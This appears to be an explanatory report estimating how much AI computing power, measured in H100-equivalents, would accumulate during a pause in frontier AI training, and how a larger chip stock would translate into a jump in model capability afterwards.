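# How much computing power would pile up during a pause in AI training

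## What a pause stockpile is and how to calculate it

A pause in AI training stops companies from training new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, but lets them keep running existing models. Proposed lengths range from six months, in an open letter of March 2023, to about ten years, in an October 2026 working paper that two of its co-authors explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Unless a pause also covers chip factories, chipmakers keep delivering AI chips while it lasts, and developers can train on the larger supply once it ends.

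*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 the industry had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of comparison. The last quarter of 2025 added about 4.5 million, the sum of the figures for five chip designers in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Four more quarters like that one would add 18 million and nearly double the total, and quarterly output has been rising. How much computing power would pile up during a pause depends on how long it lasts and how much the factories produce in that time.

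### Training, inference and the chips they share

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training finds the weights. A computer runs the model on examples, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question in ChatGPT, and does not change the weights.

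Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and largely the same chips do both. OpenAI uses its fleet, which Epoch AI puts at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference together. Specialised inference hardware is becoming more common. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes several partnerships since December 2025 that pair a general-purpose chip with one built for generating text, including Nvidia's $20 billion purchase of the inference unit of the chip company Groq. Broadcom has begun shipping Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip of its own, and Broadcom's chief executive advertises it for inference, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. But a chip that excels at inference may still be able to train, and Nvidia, whose main products do both, supplied about 65% of the computing power in Voronoi's count.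 The consultancy Deloitte doubts that the growth of inference will shift the work to cheaper special-purpose chips.

Chips delivered during a pause would therefore mostly be used to run existing models. Customers already want more of this work than the industry can supply. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to process them, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen by about 30% that year. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written for Mint by the researchers behind the ten-year proposal, relies on the same demand when it says that states could keep drawing the economic benefits of inference while training was paused. A long pause might weaken demand, since some customers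 come for each new model because it is better than the last, but the 2026 figures can't be used to measure that effect. Most of the stockpile would be chips already running in data centres, which their owners could move to training when the pause ended.

### Stockpile, overhang and jump

Discussions of pauses often treat the stock, the stockpile and the stock ratio as one quantity. The stock is all the AI chips delivered so far that are still usable. The stockpile is the chips added to the stock during the pause, minus the chips that owners retire in that time. The stock ratio is the stock when training resumes divided by the stock when the pause began.

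ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in capability requires multiplying compute (computing power, or the amount of calculation it performs). The ratio therefore matters more for capability than the number of chips. Adding 20 million H100s doubles a stock of 20 million but raises a stock of 200 million by only a tenth.

The overhang is the gap between the largest training run to date and the largest that the available chips would allow. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, proposes measuring it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. The post defines the term more broadly, as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were free to. That definition combines the unused room for larger training runs with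 the capability gain from using it, and the two can differ considerably.

Some overhang exists even without a pause. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and they used that share for inference as well as training. The largest known data centre holds the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* of November 2026, which is a small part of the world's stock. A pause widens the gap between the world's stock and the largest training run. If the factories carry on as before, the stock at the end of a pause is the same as it would have been without one, but the largest training run is still its old size. The compute used to train frontier language models has otherwise grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

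The jump is the rise in capability soon after training resumes that comes from using the larger stock. It may be much smaller than the overhang would permit, because chips used for inference belong to many owners in many places, and a developer that wanted them for one training run would have to outbid the customers they serve. *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, a laboratory catches up with where it would have been, and in the other, it continues from where it stopped at its old rate. The post places the likely outcome between the two, without specifying where. Researchers may also find better training methods during a pause, but the jump does not include the gains from those methods because they do not come from the larger stock.

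A jump also does not measure danger directly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that stops for some months while its compute keeps growing. Waiting adds risk because the laboratory is exposed for longer to any hazard at its present level of capability. Resuming with more compute removes some risk because the laboratory spends less time at each later milestone. In the paper's worked case, the two effects cancel for a pause that begins at month 12.8, and a later pause raises the total risk. If the hazard grows more than in proportion to the speed of progress, a fast catch-up can instead add risk. The paper identifies this possibility as the worry about overhang and lists the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among those who have raised it.

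### The H100-equivalent

Adding up chips requires a common unit, since a new chip may do many times the work of an old one. The H100-equivalent, or H100e, expresses a chip's speed as a multiple of the H100's, where speed is the peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second. An operation is a single multiplication or addition. "8-bit" means that each number takes up eight binary digits, and "dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication, without skipping zeros to save time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion of these operations per second and uses it as the reference value.

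Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, so one TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100e, an example used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database. The database's unit counts and totals imply about 0.3 H100e for Nvidia's older A100, 0.67 for Amazon's Trainium2 and 1.3 for AMD's MI300X. Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because developers now use them widely for inference and, at the major laboratories, for training. Using another number format would seldom change the ratios much, because halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed.

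Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy. A chip reaches its specified peak speed only if data arrive fast enough. During inference, a model reads a prompt by handling all the tokens in parallel, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. When it writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, as AI Central explains. Networking also matters, because a large model runs on many chips that must exchange results.

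In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and for communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the capacity to run agents (models that carry out longer tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A count in H100e may therefore understate how much inference a stockpile could do. H100e is a better measure for training on existing text, which processes tokens in parallel, than for reinforcement learning, in which the model must write out many attempts before its weights are adjusted based on each attempt's score.

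The operations themselves also differ somewhat between chips. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of a FuriosaAI accelerator that uses a higher-level operation than ordinary matrix multiplication and does more computation per unit of data in each step. The unit also doesn't account for software. Programmers get less useful work from a chip with immature tools, whatever its rated speed.

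The estimates themselves contain errors. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the middle value. The database covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but not smaller producers. It also counts chips when they are delivered, before they are running. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The stock ratio is more reliable than the totals, because an error that inflates the starting stock and the later output by the same proportion cancels out in the division.

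### The stock-and-flow formula

The calculation for every case is the same:

**stock at resumption = starting stock + output summed over the pause − chips retired**

Output is the number of H100e that chipmakers deliver in a year. Only the middle term, total output during the pause, differs much between policies, and it takes one of four forms. Q is annual output when the pause begins, and T is the length of the pause in years. If output grows by a factor of g each year, its rate after t years is Q × g^t, and the total over the pause is Q × (g^T − 1) / ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. If output stays constant, the total is Q × T. If a law cuts output to a fraction f of its starting level, the total is f × Q × T. If production stops, the total is zero.

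An example with invented numbers shows how much the results differ. Suppose the world has 100 million H100e and factories deliver 50 million a year when a two-year pause begins. Owners retire 10 million H100e during the pause. In the growing case, output doubles each year, and in the restricted case, a quota limits it to a fifth of its starting level.

| Output during the pause | Formula for the sum | Sum (million H100e) | Stockpile (million H100e) | Stock at resumption (million H100e) | Stock ratio |
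|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles each year | Q × (g^T − 1) / ln g | 216 | 206 | 306 | 3.1 |
| Constant | Q × T | 100 | 90 | 190 | 1.9 |
| Cut to a fifth | f × Q × T | 20 | 10 | 110 | 1.1 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −10 | 90 | 0.9 |

The sum in the top row is 216 million because output grows throughout each year. The annual rate is 50 million on the first day and reaches 100 million by the end of the first year, so that year yields about 72 million and the next about 144 million. Adding 50 million and 100 million gives only 150 million because it leaves out the growth within each year. With this growth, doubling the length of the pause more than doubles the stockpile. Four years of annual doubling would add about 1,080 million H100e, five times the two-year figure, while four years of constant output would add 200 million, only twice the two-year figure.

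The total also depends on how the quota is defined. In the restricted row, the quota is a fifth of initial output. If the law instead allowed a fifth of what factories would otherwise have made, the quota would grow with the industry, and the total would be 43 million instead of 20 million.

In the growing case, the stock ratio is simply g^T if the starting stock came from output that had long been growing at the same rate and owners had retired few chips. The starting stock then equals Q / ln g. The invented example does not meet this condition, because its starting stock is too large for its output, so its ratio is 3.1 instead of 4. The real industry nearly meets it. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and at that rate Q / ln g is 1.09 years' output. The figures for the end of 2025, 20 million H100e in total and 18 million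 a year at the latest rate, give 1.11.

Retirements are the least certain term. Epoch AI does not subtract them, because chips last several years and recent deliveries make up most of the stock. This simplification is safe for a pause of months but less so for one of many years, especially if no new chips are being made to replace the old ones.

*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes the overhang argument against a pause. Hardware would keep improving during the pause, so developers could afterwards train with far more compute than anyone had used before. Capability would then rise extremely fast, perhaps in a single leap, until it returned to its earlier trend. The essay counters that other technologies offer no example of such an overhang.

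## How much computing power chipmakers ship each year

Chipmakers shipped about 5 million H100e in 2024 and about 13 million in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 they were shipping roughly 8 to 9 million a quarter. They seldom disclose how many AI chips they sell, so these totals are estimates. Most are based on the work of Epoch AI, which infers the number of chips from revenue, prices and executives' occasional remarks.

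The fourth quarter of 2025 is the latest with estimates for all the main designers. Voronoi's chart gives Nvidia 2.96 million H100e, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. Epoch AI's own pages support the Huawei, Amazon and Nvidia figures. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates Huawei's output for all of 2025 at 530,000 H100e, an average of 132,500 a quarter. It estimates that Amazon received about 650,000 Trainium2 chips in the second half of the year, or 218,000 H100e a quarter. A calculation below reproduces the Nvidia figure. The Google and AMD figures come only from the chart.

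| Designer | 2024 (million H100e) | 2025 (million H100e) | Fourth quarter of 2025 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 3.3 | 8.6 | 2.96 |
| Google | 0.7 | 2–3 | 0.98 |
| AMD | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| Amazon | 0.2–0.4 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| Huawei | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Total | about 5 | about 13 | 4.5 |

For Nvidia and Google, the 2024 column adds up the quarterly rows in Epoch AI's data table. The 2025 column is rougher because Epoch AI's only figure for the full year is a combined one, more than 10 million H100e sold by the designers it covers. The split between them comes from Epoch AI's chip counts and revenue estimates. The 2025 sum agrees with the cumulative total, since about 6.6 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were sold by the end of 2024, leaving 13.4 million for 2025.

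### From revenue to H100e

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but not its unit sales. To estimate unit sales, Epoch AI isolates the revenue from AI processors, splits it by chip model, divides each model's revenue by an average price and converts the resulting chip counts to H100e.

For example, NVIDIA (2025) reported data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion for August to October 2025. Some of that came from networking equipment, the switches and cables that connect chips. Computing products brought in 84.5% of data-centre revenue over the first three quarters of that fiscal year, and at that share, computing revenue for the quarter would be $43.3 billion. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of computing revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. At 97%, hardware revenue would be $42.0 billion.

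The next step is to divide this sum among chip models. Nvidia was then selling the last of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and two versions of its successor, Blackwell. Most Blackwell chips went into rack-sized systems, where the two versions are called GB200 and GB300. The GB300 had reached two-thirds of Blackwell sales. I assume Hopper made up 5% of spending, which is between its shares in the third and fourth calendar quarters. Prices are the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges. Both Blackwell versions perform about 5,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, 2.53 times as many as the H100.

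| Chip | Revenue ($ billion) | Price per chip | Chips sold | H100e per chip | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100/H200 | 2.1 | $25,600 | 82,000 | 1 | 0.08 |
| GB200 | 13.3 | $37,200 | 358,000 | 2.53 | 0.90 |
| GB300 | 26.6 | $43,200 | 616,000 | 2.53 | 1.56 |
| Total | 42.0 | | 1,056,000 | | 2.54 |

Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters do, so Epoch AI spreads the sales over calendar quarters at a constant rate. For October to December 2025, Epoch AI's table of spending by chip lists $0.6 billion for the H100 and H200, $15.5 billion for the GB200 and $32.0 billion for the GB300. At the same prices, that spending buys 2.95 million H100e, within 1% of the figure in Voronoi's chart.

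The spending table lists the GB300 at 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar and the GB200 at 1.76. The GB300's score should be about 1.5, because the chip is no faster than the GB200 in 8-bit work and costs more. The higher score probably reflects 4-bit arithmetic, in which the GB300 is about 50% faster than the GB200. Counting chips that way would raise Nvidia's total for the quarter from 3 million to about 4 million H100e.

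AMD also reports data-centre revenue, but the figure combines its Instinct AI chips with ordinary server processors. Epoch AI starts from AMD's disclosures that Instinct revenue passed $5 billion in 2024 and that MI300 series revenue passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. For later quarters, it estimates the Instinct share from product launches and comments on earnings calls. Its estimate for the third quarter of 2025 is 40% to 53% of the $4.34 billion in data-centre revenue. It then divides Instinct revenue by reported prices to get the number of chips, which cost roughly $10,000 per H100e.

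Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through Broadcom, which handles the physical design and manufacturing orders. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2025 fiscal year. About 65% of that came from custom processors, and Google accounted for around 90% of the custom processor revenue, so Google paid Broadcom about $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU from the cost of its parts and Broadcom's profit margin. A TPUv7 costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make, and at a margin near 60%, Google pays about $12,000. The mix of models matters a lot because Broadcom switches production from one generation to the next quickly.

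Amazon does not report revenue from its Trainium chips in a form that allows this calculation. Epoch AI instead relies on Amazon's statement in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or already in operation. It then uses analysts' production estimates to spread the total over the preceding quarters. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines conflicting outside estimates. It assumes about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000, perhaps because the department counted only chips made entirely within China.

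### How wrong the estimates could be

Nvidia's 90% intervals are narrower than the usual factor of about 1.5 either way. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's table gives 791,000 H100 and H200 chips, with an interval of 676,000 to 930,000. Google's v6e, which was just entering production that quarter, has a middle estimate of 37,000 H100e and an interval of 15,000 to 67,000. Epoch AI says it is most confident about Nvidia and least certain about Amazon, whose rows have no intervals. In its notes, Epoch AI calls the intervals for Huawei's unit counts "relatively unprincipled".

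Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the total, so an error in the estimate of its shipments would matter most. That estimate can be checked against the company's own figures. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Using Huang's numbers instead would add about 0.9 million H100e to the stock, or 4%.

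Other designers' figures have moved much more. In January 2026 Epoch AI's table carried the note "Relatively confident that total Trainium2 shipments were >2M". Two months later, after Amazon's disclosure, Epoch AI cut its estimate from 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million (Epoch AI, *Changelog*). In January it had also raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, although its chip count rose by only 5%, because it concluded that Broadcom had moved to newer models faster than it had assumed. The Trainium2 correction removed about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4% of the world's stock, so a large mistake about one of the smaller designers has a limited effect on the total. A mistake about Nvidia's prices would change the total more, and it would persist because the model applies similar prices every quarter.

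Epoch AI's count now includes a smaller Chinese designer, Cambricon, whose 110,000 chips in 2025 amounted to only about 30,000 H100e. It leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, Intel's Gaudi, and start-ups such as Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. Epoch AI believes these together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Meta had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips by March 2026, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of the H100's speed. The count also excludes gaming processors.

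The omissions may matter more from 2026 onwards. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* lists custom chips for OpenAI and Meta among the products Broadcom is shipping more of. A count that covers only the established designers would miss part of the industry's growth.

### Shipments in 2026

No complete set of estimates by designer covers 2026, but company results allow a rough count. Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That was 21% more than in the previous quarter, when it was therefore $88.9 billion. The best available source for the two quarters before that is AI Chip Wars (2026), a website that collects chip statistics with little documentation.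 It gives $75.2 billion for February to April and $193.7 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January. Subtracting the first three quarters of that fiscal year leaves $62.3 billion for the fourth.

| Nvidia's fiscal quarter | Data-centre revenue ($ billion) | Estimated shipments (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 51.2 | 2.5 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 62.3 | 3.1 |
| February–April 2026 | 75.2 | 3.6 |
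| May–July 2026 | 88.9 | 4.3 |
| August–October 2026 | 107.6 | 5.8–6.6 |

The shipment figures in the table were calculated in the same way as the worked quarter, with 82% of data-centre revenue attributed to computing hardware. Those from February 2026 onward were calculated assuming that all Blackwell sales were GB300s at the 2025 price. If Nvidia has since raised its prices, the true figures are lower.

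The last row has a range because of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, which brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. Nvidia rates a Rubin chip at about 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes it equal to about 8.8 H100e, or three and a half Blackwells. AI Chip Wars lists its speed as 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Halving that, the usual way to convert from 4-bit to 8-bit, would give 12.6 H100e, but the 4-bit figure applies to inference.

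Nvidia does not publish Rubin's price, so the table below is based on an assumed price of $60,000 to $90,000 per chip, 1.4 to 2.1 times the price of a GB300.

| Chip | Price per chip | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100/H200 | $25,600 | 1 | $25,600 |
| Nvidia GB200 | $37,200 | 2.53 | $14,700 |
| Nvidia GB300 | $43,200 | 2.53 | $17,100 |
| Nvidia Rubin (assumed price) | $60,000–90,000 | 8.8 | $6,800–10,200 |
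| Google TPUv7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,200 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $6,000 |

At those prices, a dollar spent on Rubin buys 1.7 to 2.5 times as many H100e as a dollar spent on the GB300. That advantage would disappear only if a Rubin chip cost about $150,000. The move from the GB200 to the GB300 instead reduced the H100e bought per dollar, because buyers paid about 16% more for extra memory and the same 8-bit speed. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to output while one generation replaces another. Nvidia's revenue from August to October 2026 would correspond to about 5.2 million H100e if it had all come from GB300s, but 9 to 13 million if it had all come from Rubin. As Rubin makes up more of Nvidia's sales, output could rise considerably in 2027 even if customers spend no more.

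Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, up from 1 million in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The number of chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from newer TPU models. Second-quarter shipments were barely above the 976,000 H100e of late 2025, so nearly all the growth since then came in the third quarter.

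Broadcom's accounts are consistent with this estimate. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports $16.7 billion in AI semiconductor revenue for the company's third fiscal quarter. If custom processors made up 65% of that, as in 2025, and Google's share of them was the 78% that the bank HSBC forecast for 2026, TPUs brought in about $8.5 billion. That is $10,600 for each of 800,000 chips, which is within Epoch AI's range for the TPUv7. Broadcom expects its AI revenue to rise another 30% in the following quarter, to $21.7 billion. Some of these TPUs go to the AI developer Anthropic, so TPU shipments no longer measure Google's own computing capacity.

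There is less evidence for the other designers. VoxBooster (2026), another statistics website, gives AMD's data-centre revenue as $5.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 57% on the year. That growth rate is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of $3.67 billion for the first quarter of 2025. If Instinct chips earned 40% to 50% of AMD's data-centre revenue, the company shipped about 230,000 to 290,000 H100e, slightly more than at the end of 2025. Amazon has begun delivering Trainium3 but has not disclosed volumes, and Epoch AI's count did not include the chip as of February 2026. Huawei planned to double production of its main chip during 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, and Cambricon aimed for 500,000 units.

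Adding these estimates gives a total of about 8 to 9 million H100e for July to September 2026, nearly double the 4.5 million of the fourth quarter of 2025. Nvidia accounts for 5.3 to 5.8 million after the adjustment to calendar quarters, and Google for about 2 million. The remaining designers probably add 0.6 to 1 million, given that they shipped 0.6 million in late 2025.

### How fast output is growing

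Epoch AI has published growth rates for three different measures of computing power. The world's total stock has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Quarterly sales have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. In an older series that starts in 2019, the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips grew by a factor of 2.3 a year.

Much of the difference comes from the periods covered. Epoch AI notes that quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. That surge weighs heavily in an average that starts in 2022, whereas the older Nvidia series also includes the slower years before the surge. The Nvidia series must end before Blackwell sales became large, because it shows Hopper chips making up 77% of Nvidia's computing power, while Epoch AI's counts put Blackwell well ahead by October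 2025.

The series also cover different companies. The 3.3 figure includes designers other than Nvidia, and Epoch AI's records for them begin only in 2023 for most of Google's chips and in 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei. The starting stock omits chips that these companies sold earlier, which makes growth since then look somewhat faster than it was.

A stock also takes time to reflect a slowdown in sales. Because it includes the output of earlier years, it keeps growing faster than output for a while after a surge, and then its growth rate falls towards that of output. The stock tripled in 2025, from about 6.6 million to 20 million H100e, but Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that it had grown 2.6-fold over the latest year. The 2.5 is therefore the right rate for chips yet to be made, since the 3.3 mainly reflects past growth.

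It is uncertain whether shipments will keep growing 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it was not statistically significant, and the data ended in July 2026, before Nvidia had recorded any Rubin sales. Nvidia's later results are evidence against a near-term slowdown. From August to October 2026 it shipped between 2.3 and 2.6 times as many H100e as a year earlier, by the estimates above. It forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, with no data-centre computing sales to China, as Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports.

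Nvidia's orders from its own suppliers also point to growth. Its supply and capacity commitments rose from $119 billion at the end of April 2026 to $390 billion at the end of October, and it expects to fulfil $203 billion of them in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028. At its latest margin, Nvidia spends about $29 billion a quarter producing what it sells, or $117 billion a year. But part of the increase in commitments may reflect higher prices for parts. Nvidia attributes the latest rise mainly to multiyear contracts for memory, and it expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%.

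The choice of growth rate matters much more for a long pause than for a short one. If chipmakers start at 18 million H100e a year, they ship 28 million over the next year if output grows 2.3x a year, 29 million at 2.5x and 35 million at 3.3x. Over three years, they ship about 240, 290 and 530 million.

### The baseline

Every forward-looking case starts from figures for the end of 2025: a **stock of 20 million H100e** and **output of 18 million H100e a year**. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put the stock at more than 15 million, but its Nvidia data ran only to October 2025. Adding the fourth quarter brings the total to about 20 million. The output figure is four times the fourth quarter's 4.5 million, which is slightly low for the last day of the year because sales were rising within the quarter.

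If output has kept growing 2.5-fold a year since then, the stock and output have changed as follows.

| Date | Stock (million H100e) | Output (million H100e a year) | Output divided by stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 (baseline) | 20 | 18 | 0.90 |
| End of September 2026 | 39 | 36 | 0.91 |
| End of 2026 | 50 | 45 | 0.91 |

The count of 8 to 9 million for the third quarter of 2026 equals 32 to 36 million a year, which is close to the middle row. The bottom row is a projection. Complete estimates for 2026 would be a better starting point, but the older date barely affects the stock ratio because output and the stock have grown together. A one-year pause with constant output would multiply the stock by 1.9 whether it began at the end of 2025 or a year later, but it would add 18 million H100e in the first case and 45 million in the second.

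## How a larger chip stock becomes a jump in capability

A one-year pause with constant chip output would multiply the baseline stock by 1.9. The capability of the first models trained afterwards would rise less than proportionally, because capability grows with the logarithm of training compute, so each doubling adds about as much as the one before. Estimates published in 2025 imply that a stock ratio of 1.9 is worth roughly two to three months of recent progress.

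### The size of the largest training runs

The compute of a training run is the product of four quantities:

**training compute = chips × speed × utilization × time**

Speed is the peak number of operations a chip can perform each second. Utilization is the fraction of that peak the chips reach in practice, which is below 100% because they spend part of the time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose a developer trains a model on 250,000 H100e for 150 days (about 13 million seconds) at 40% utilization, and each H100e performs 10^15 operations a second. The run takes about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. The assumed speed is half the H100's 8-bit peak, which is about right for training in 16-bit numbers. A run entirely in 8-bit numbers at the same utilization would reach 2.6 × 10^27 operations.

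Chips and time are interchangeable in this formula. With 1.9 times as many chips, the developer could do 1.9 times as much training in 150 days, or finish the original run in 79 days.

These numbers are close to those of a real training run. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the ten-year proposal, told Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate data centre in Texas. If those were Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 100,000 of them equal about 250,000 H100e.

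A fleet of that size is 1.25% of the baseline stock and about 0.6% of the 39 million H100e that probably existed by September 2026. A developer that could train on the whole baseline stock for 150 days would do 80 times as much computation, about 10^29 operations. The overhang was therefore nearly two orders of magnitude before any pause, and a year of constant chip output would add another 0.28 of an order of magnitude.

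### Who could train on the extra chips

A larger world stock of chips helps a developer only if that developer can get them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

| Developer | Compute in use (million H100e) | 90% interval | Multiple of a 250,000 H100e fleet |
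|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 7.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 6.3 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 4.8 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 4.0 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 2.5 |

The five used about 6.1 million H100e, or 31% of all the chips sold by then. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025, which left about 870,000 H100e for research, enough for a run 3.5 times as large as the example. But most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other labs.

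At the end of 2025, the largest training run was limited by developers' budgets and their other uses for chips, not by the number of chips in the world. In its model of Anthropic's spending, Epoch AI assumes a price of about $1.95 per H100e-hour in 2024. At that price, the example run would cost $1.8 billion. A run of the same length on the entire baseline stock would cost $140 billion, before accounting for how much such a purchase would raise prices. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025 and has committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

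Not owning chips is less of a barrier than lacking the money to rent them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100e, from its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI). Epoch AI notes that Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

Demand for inference could be harder to overcome, because a developer that wanted more chips for training would have to outbid paying customers or turn away its own. Those customers would probably be using more of the stock the longer the pause lasted.

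The world's stock of chips could still limit developers' growth in a pause of many years. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock grew more slowly. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, two developers that together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total hold about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production allowed. A training pause would probably delay this point, because the developers would have less reason to buy chips.

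The simplest assumption is that the first training run after a pause uses the same share of the world's chip stock as the last run before it. Compute per run then grows by the same factor as the stock.

### What a given stock ratio is worth

The training compute of frontier language models has grown four- to fivefold a year. At five times a year, a stock ratio corresponds to this many months of earlier growth:

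**months = 12 × ln(stock ratio) ÷ ln 5**

With constant chip output, the stock would grow 1.9-fold during a twelve-month pause, equivalent to 4.8 months of growth in training compute (5.6 months if training compute grows fourfold a year). If output kept growing and the stock rose 2.5-fold, the figure would be 6.8 months. Training compute has grown faster than the stock because developers have given each new run a larger share of the world's chips, or more time.

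Converting compute into capability requires an estimate that holds training methods fixed, since compute and methods have improved together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made one. They first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single capability scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year. They then compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models. The members of a family share the same data and methods, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. On average across the families, the relationship was:

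**capability gain = 0.168 × ln(increase in compute)**

A 1.9-fold increase in compute adds 0.11 units of capability, about a tenth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. At 0.55 units a year, that is 2.4 months of progress. Training compute took 4.8 months to grow by that much, but it supplied only half of the progress in that time, and better methods supplied the other half. The coefficient relating compute to capability ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 between model families, which gives 1.7 to 2.8 months.

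A different measure gives a similar answer. METR, which tests AI models, reports a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found that within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the time horizon rises with training compute to the power of about 0.454, so doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute. A stock ratio of 1.9 lengthens the horizon by 34%. That is 2.9 months of progress if horizons double every seven months, the average from 2019 to 2025, or 1.7 months if they double every four months, the rate METR's researchers identified for 2024 onwards.

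| Stock ratio | Orders of magnitude | Months of growth in training compute | Capability gain (units) | Months of frontier progress | Time horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 1.04 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 3.0 | 0.07 | 1.5 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 0.28 | 4.8 | 0.11 | 2.4 | 1.34 |
| 2.5 | 0.40 | 6.8 | 0.15 | 3.4 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 12.0 | 0.27 | 5.9 | 2.08 |
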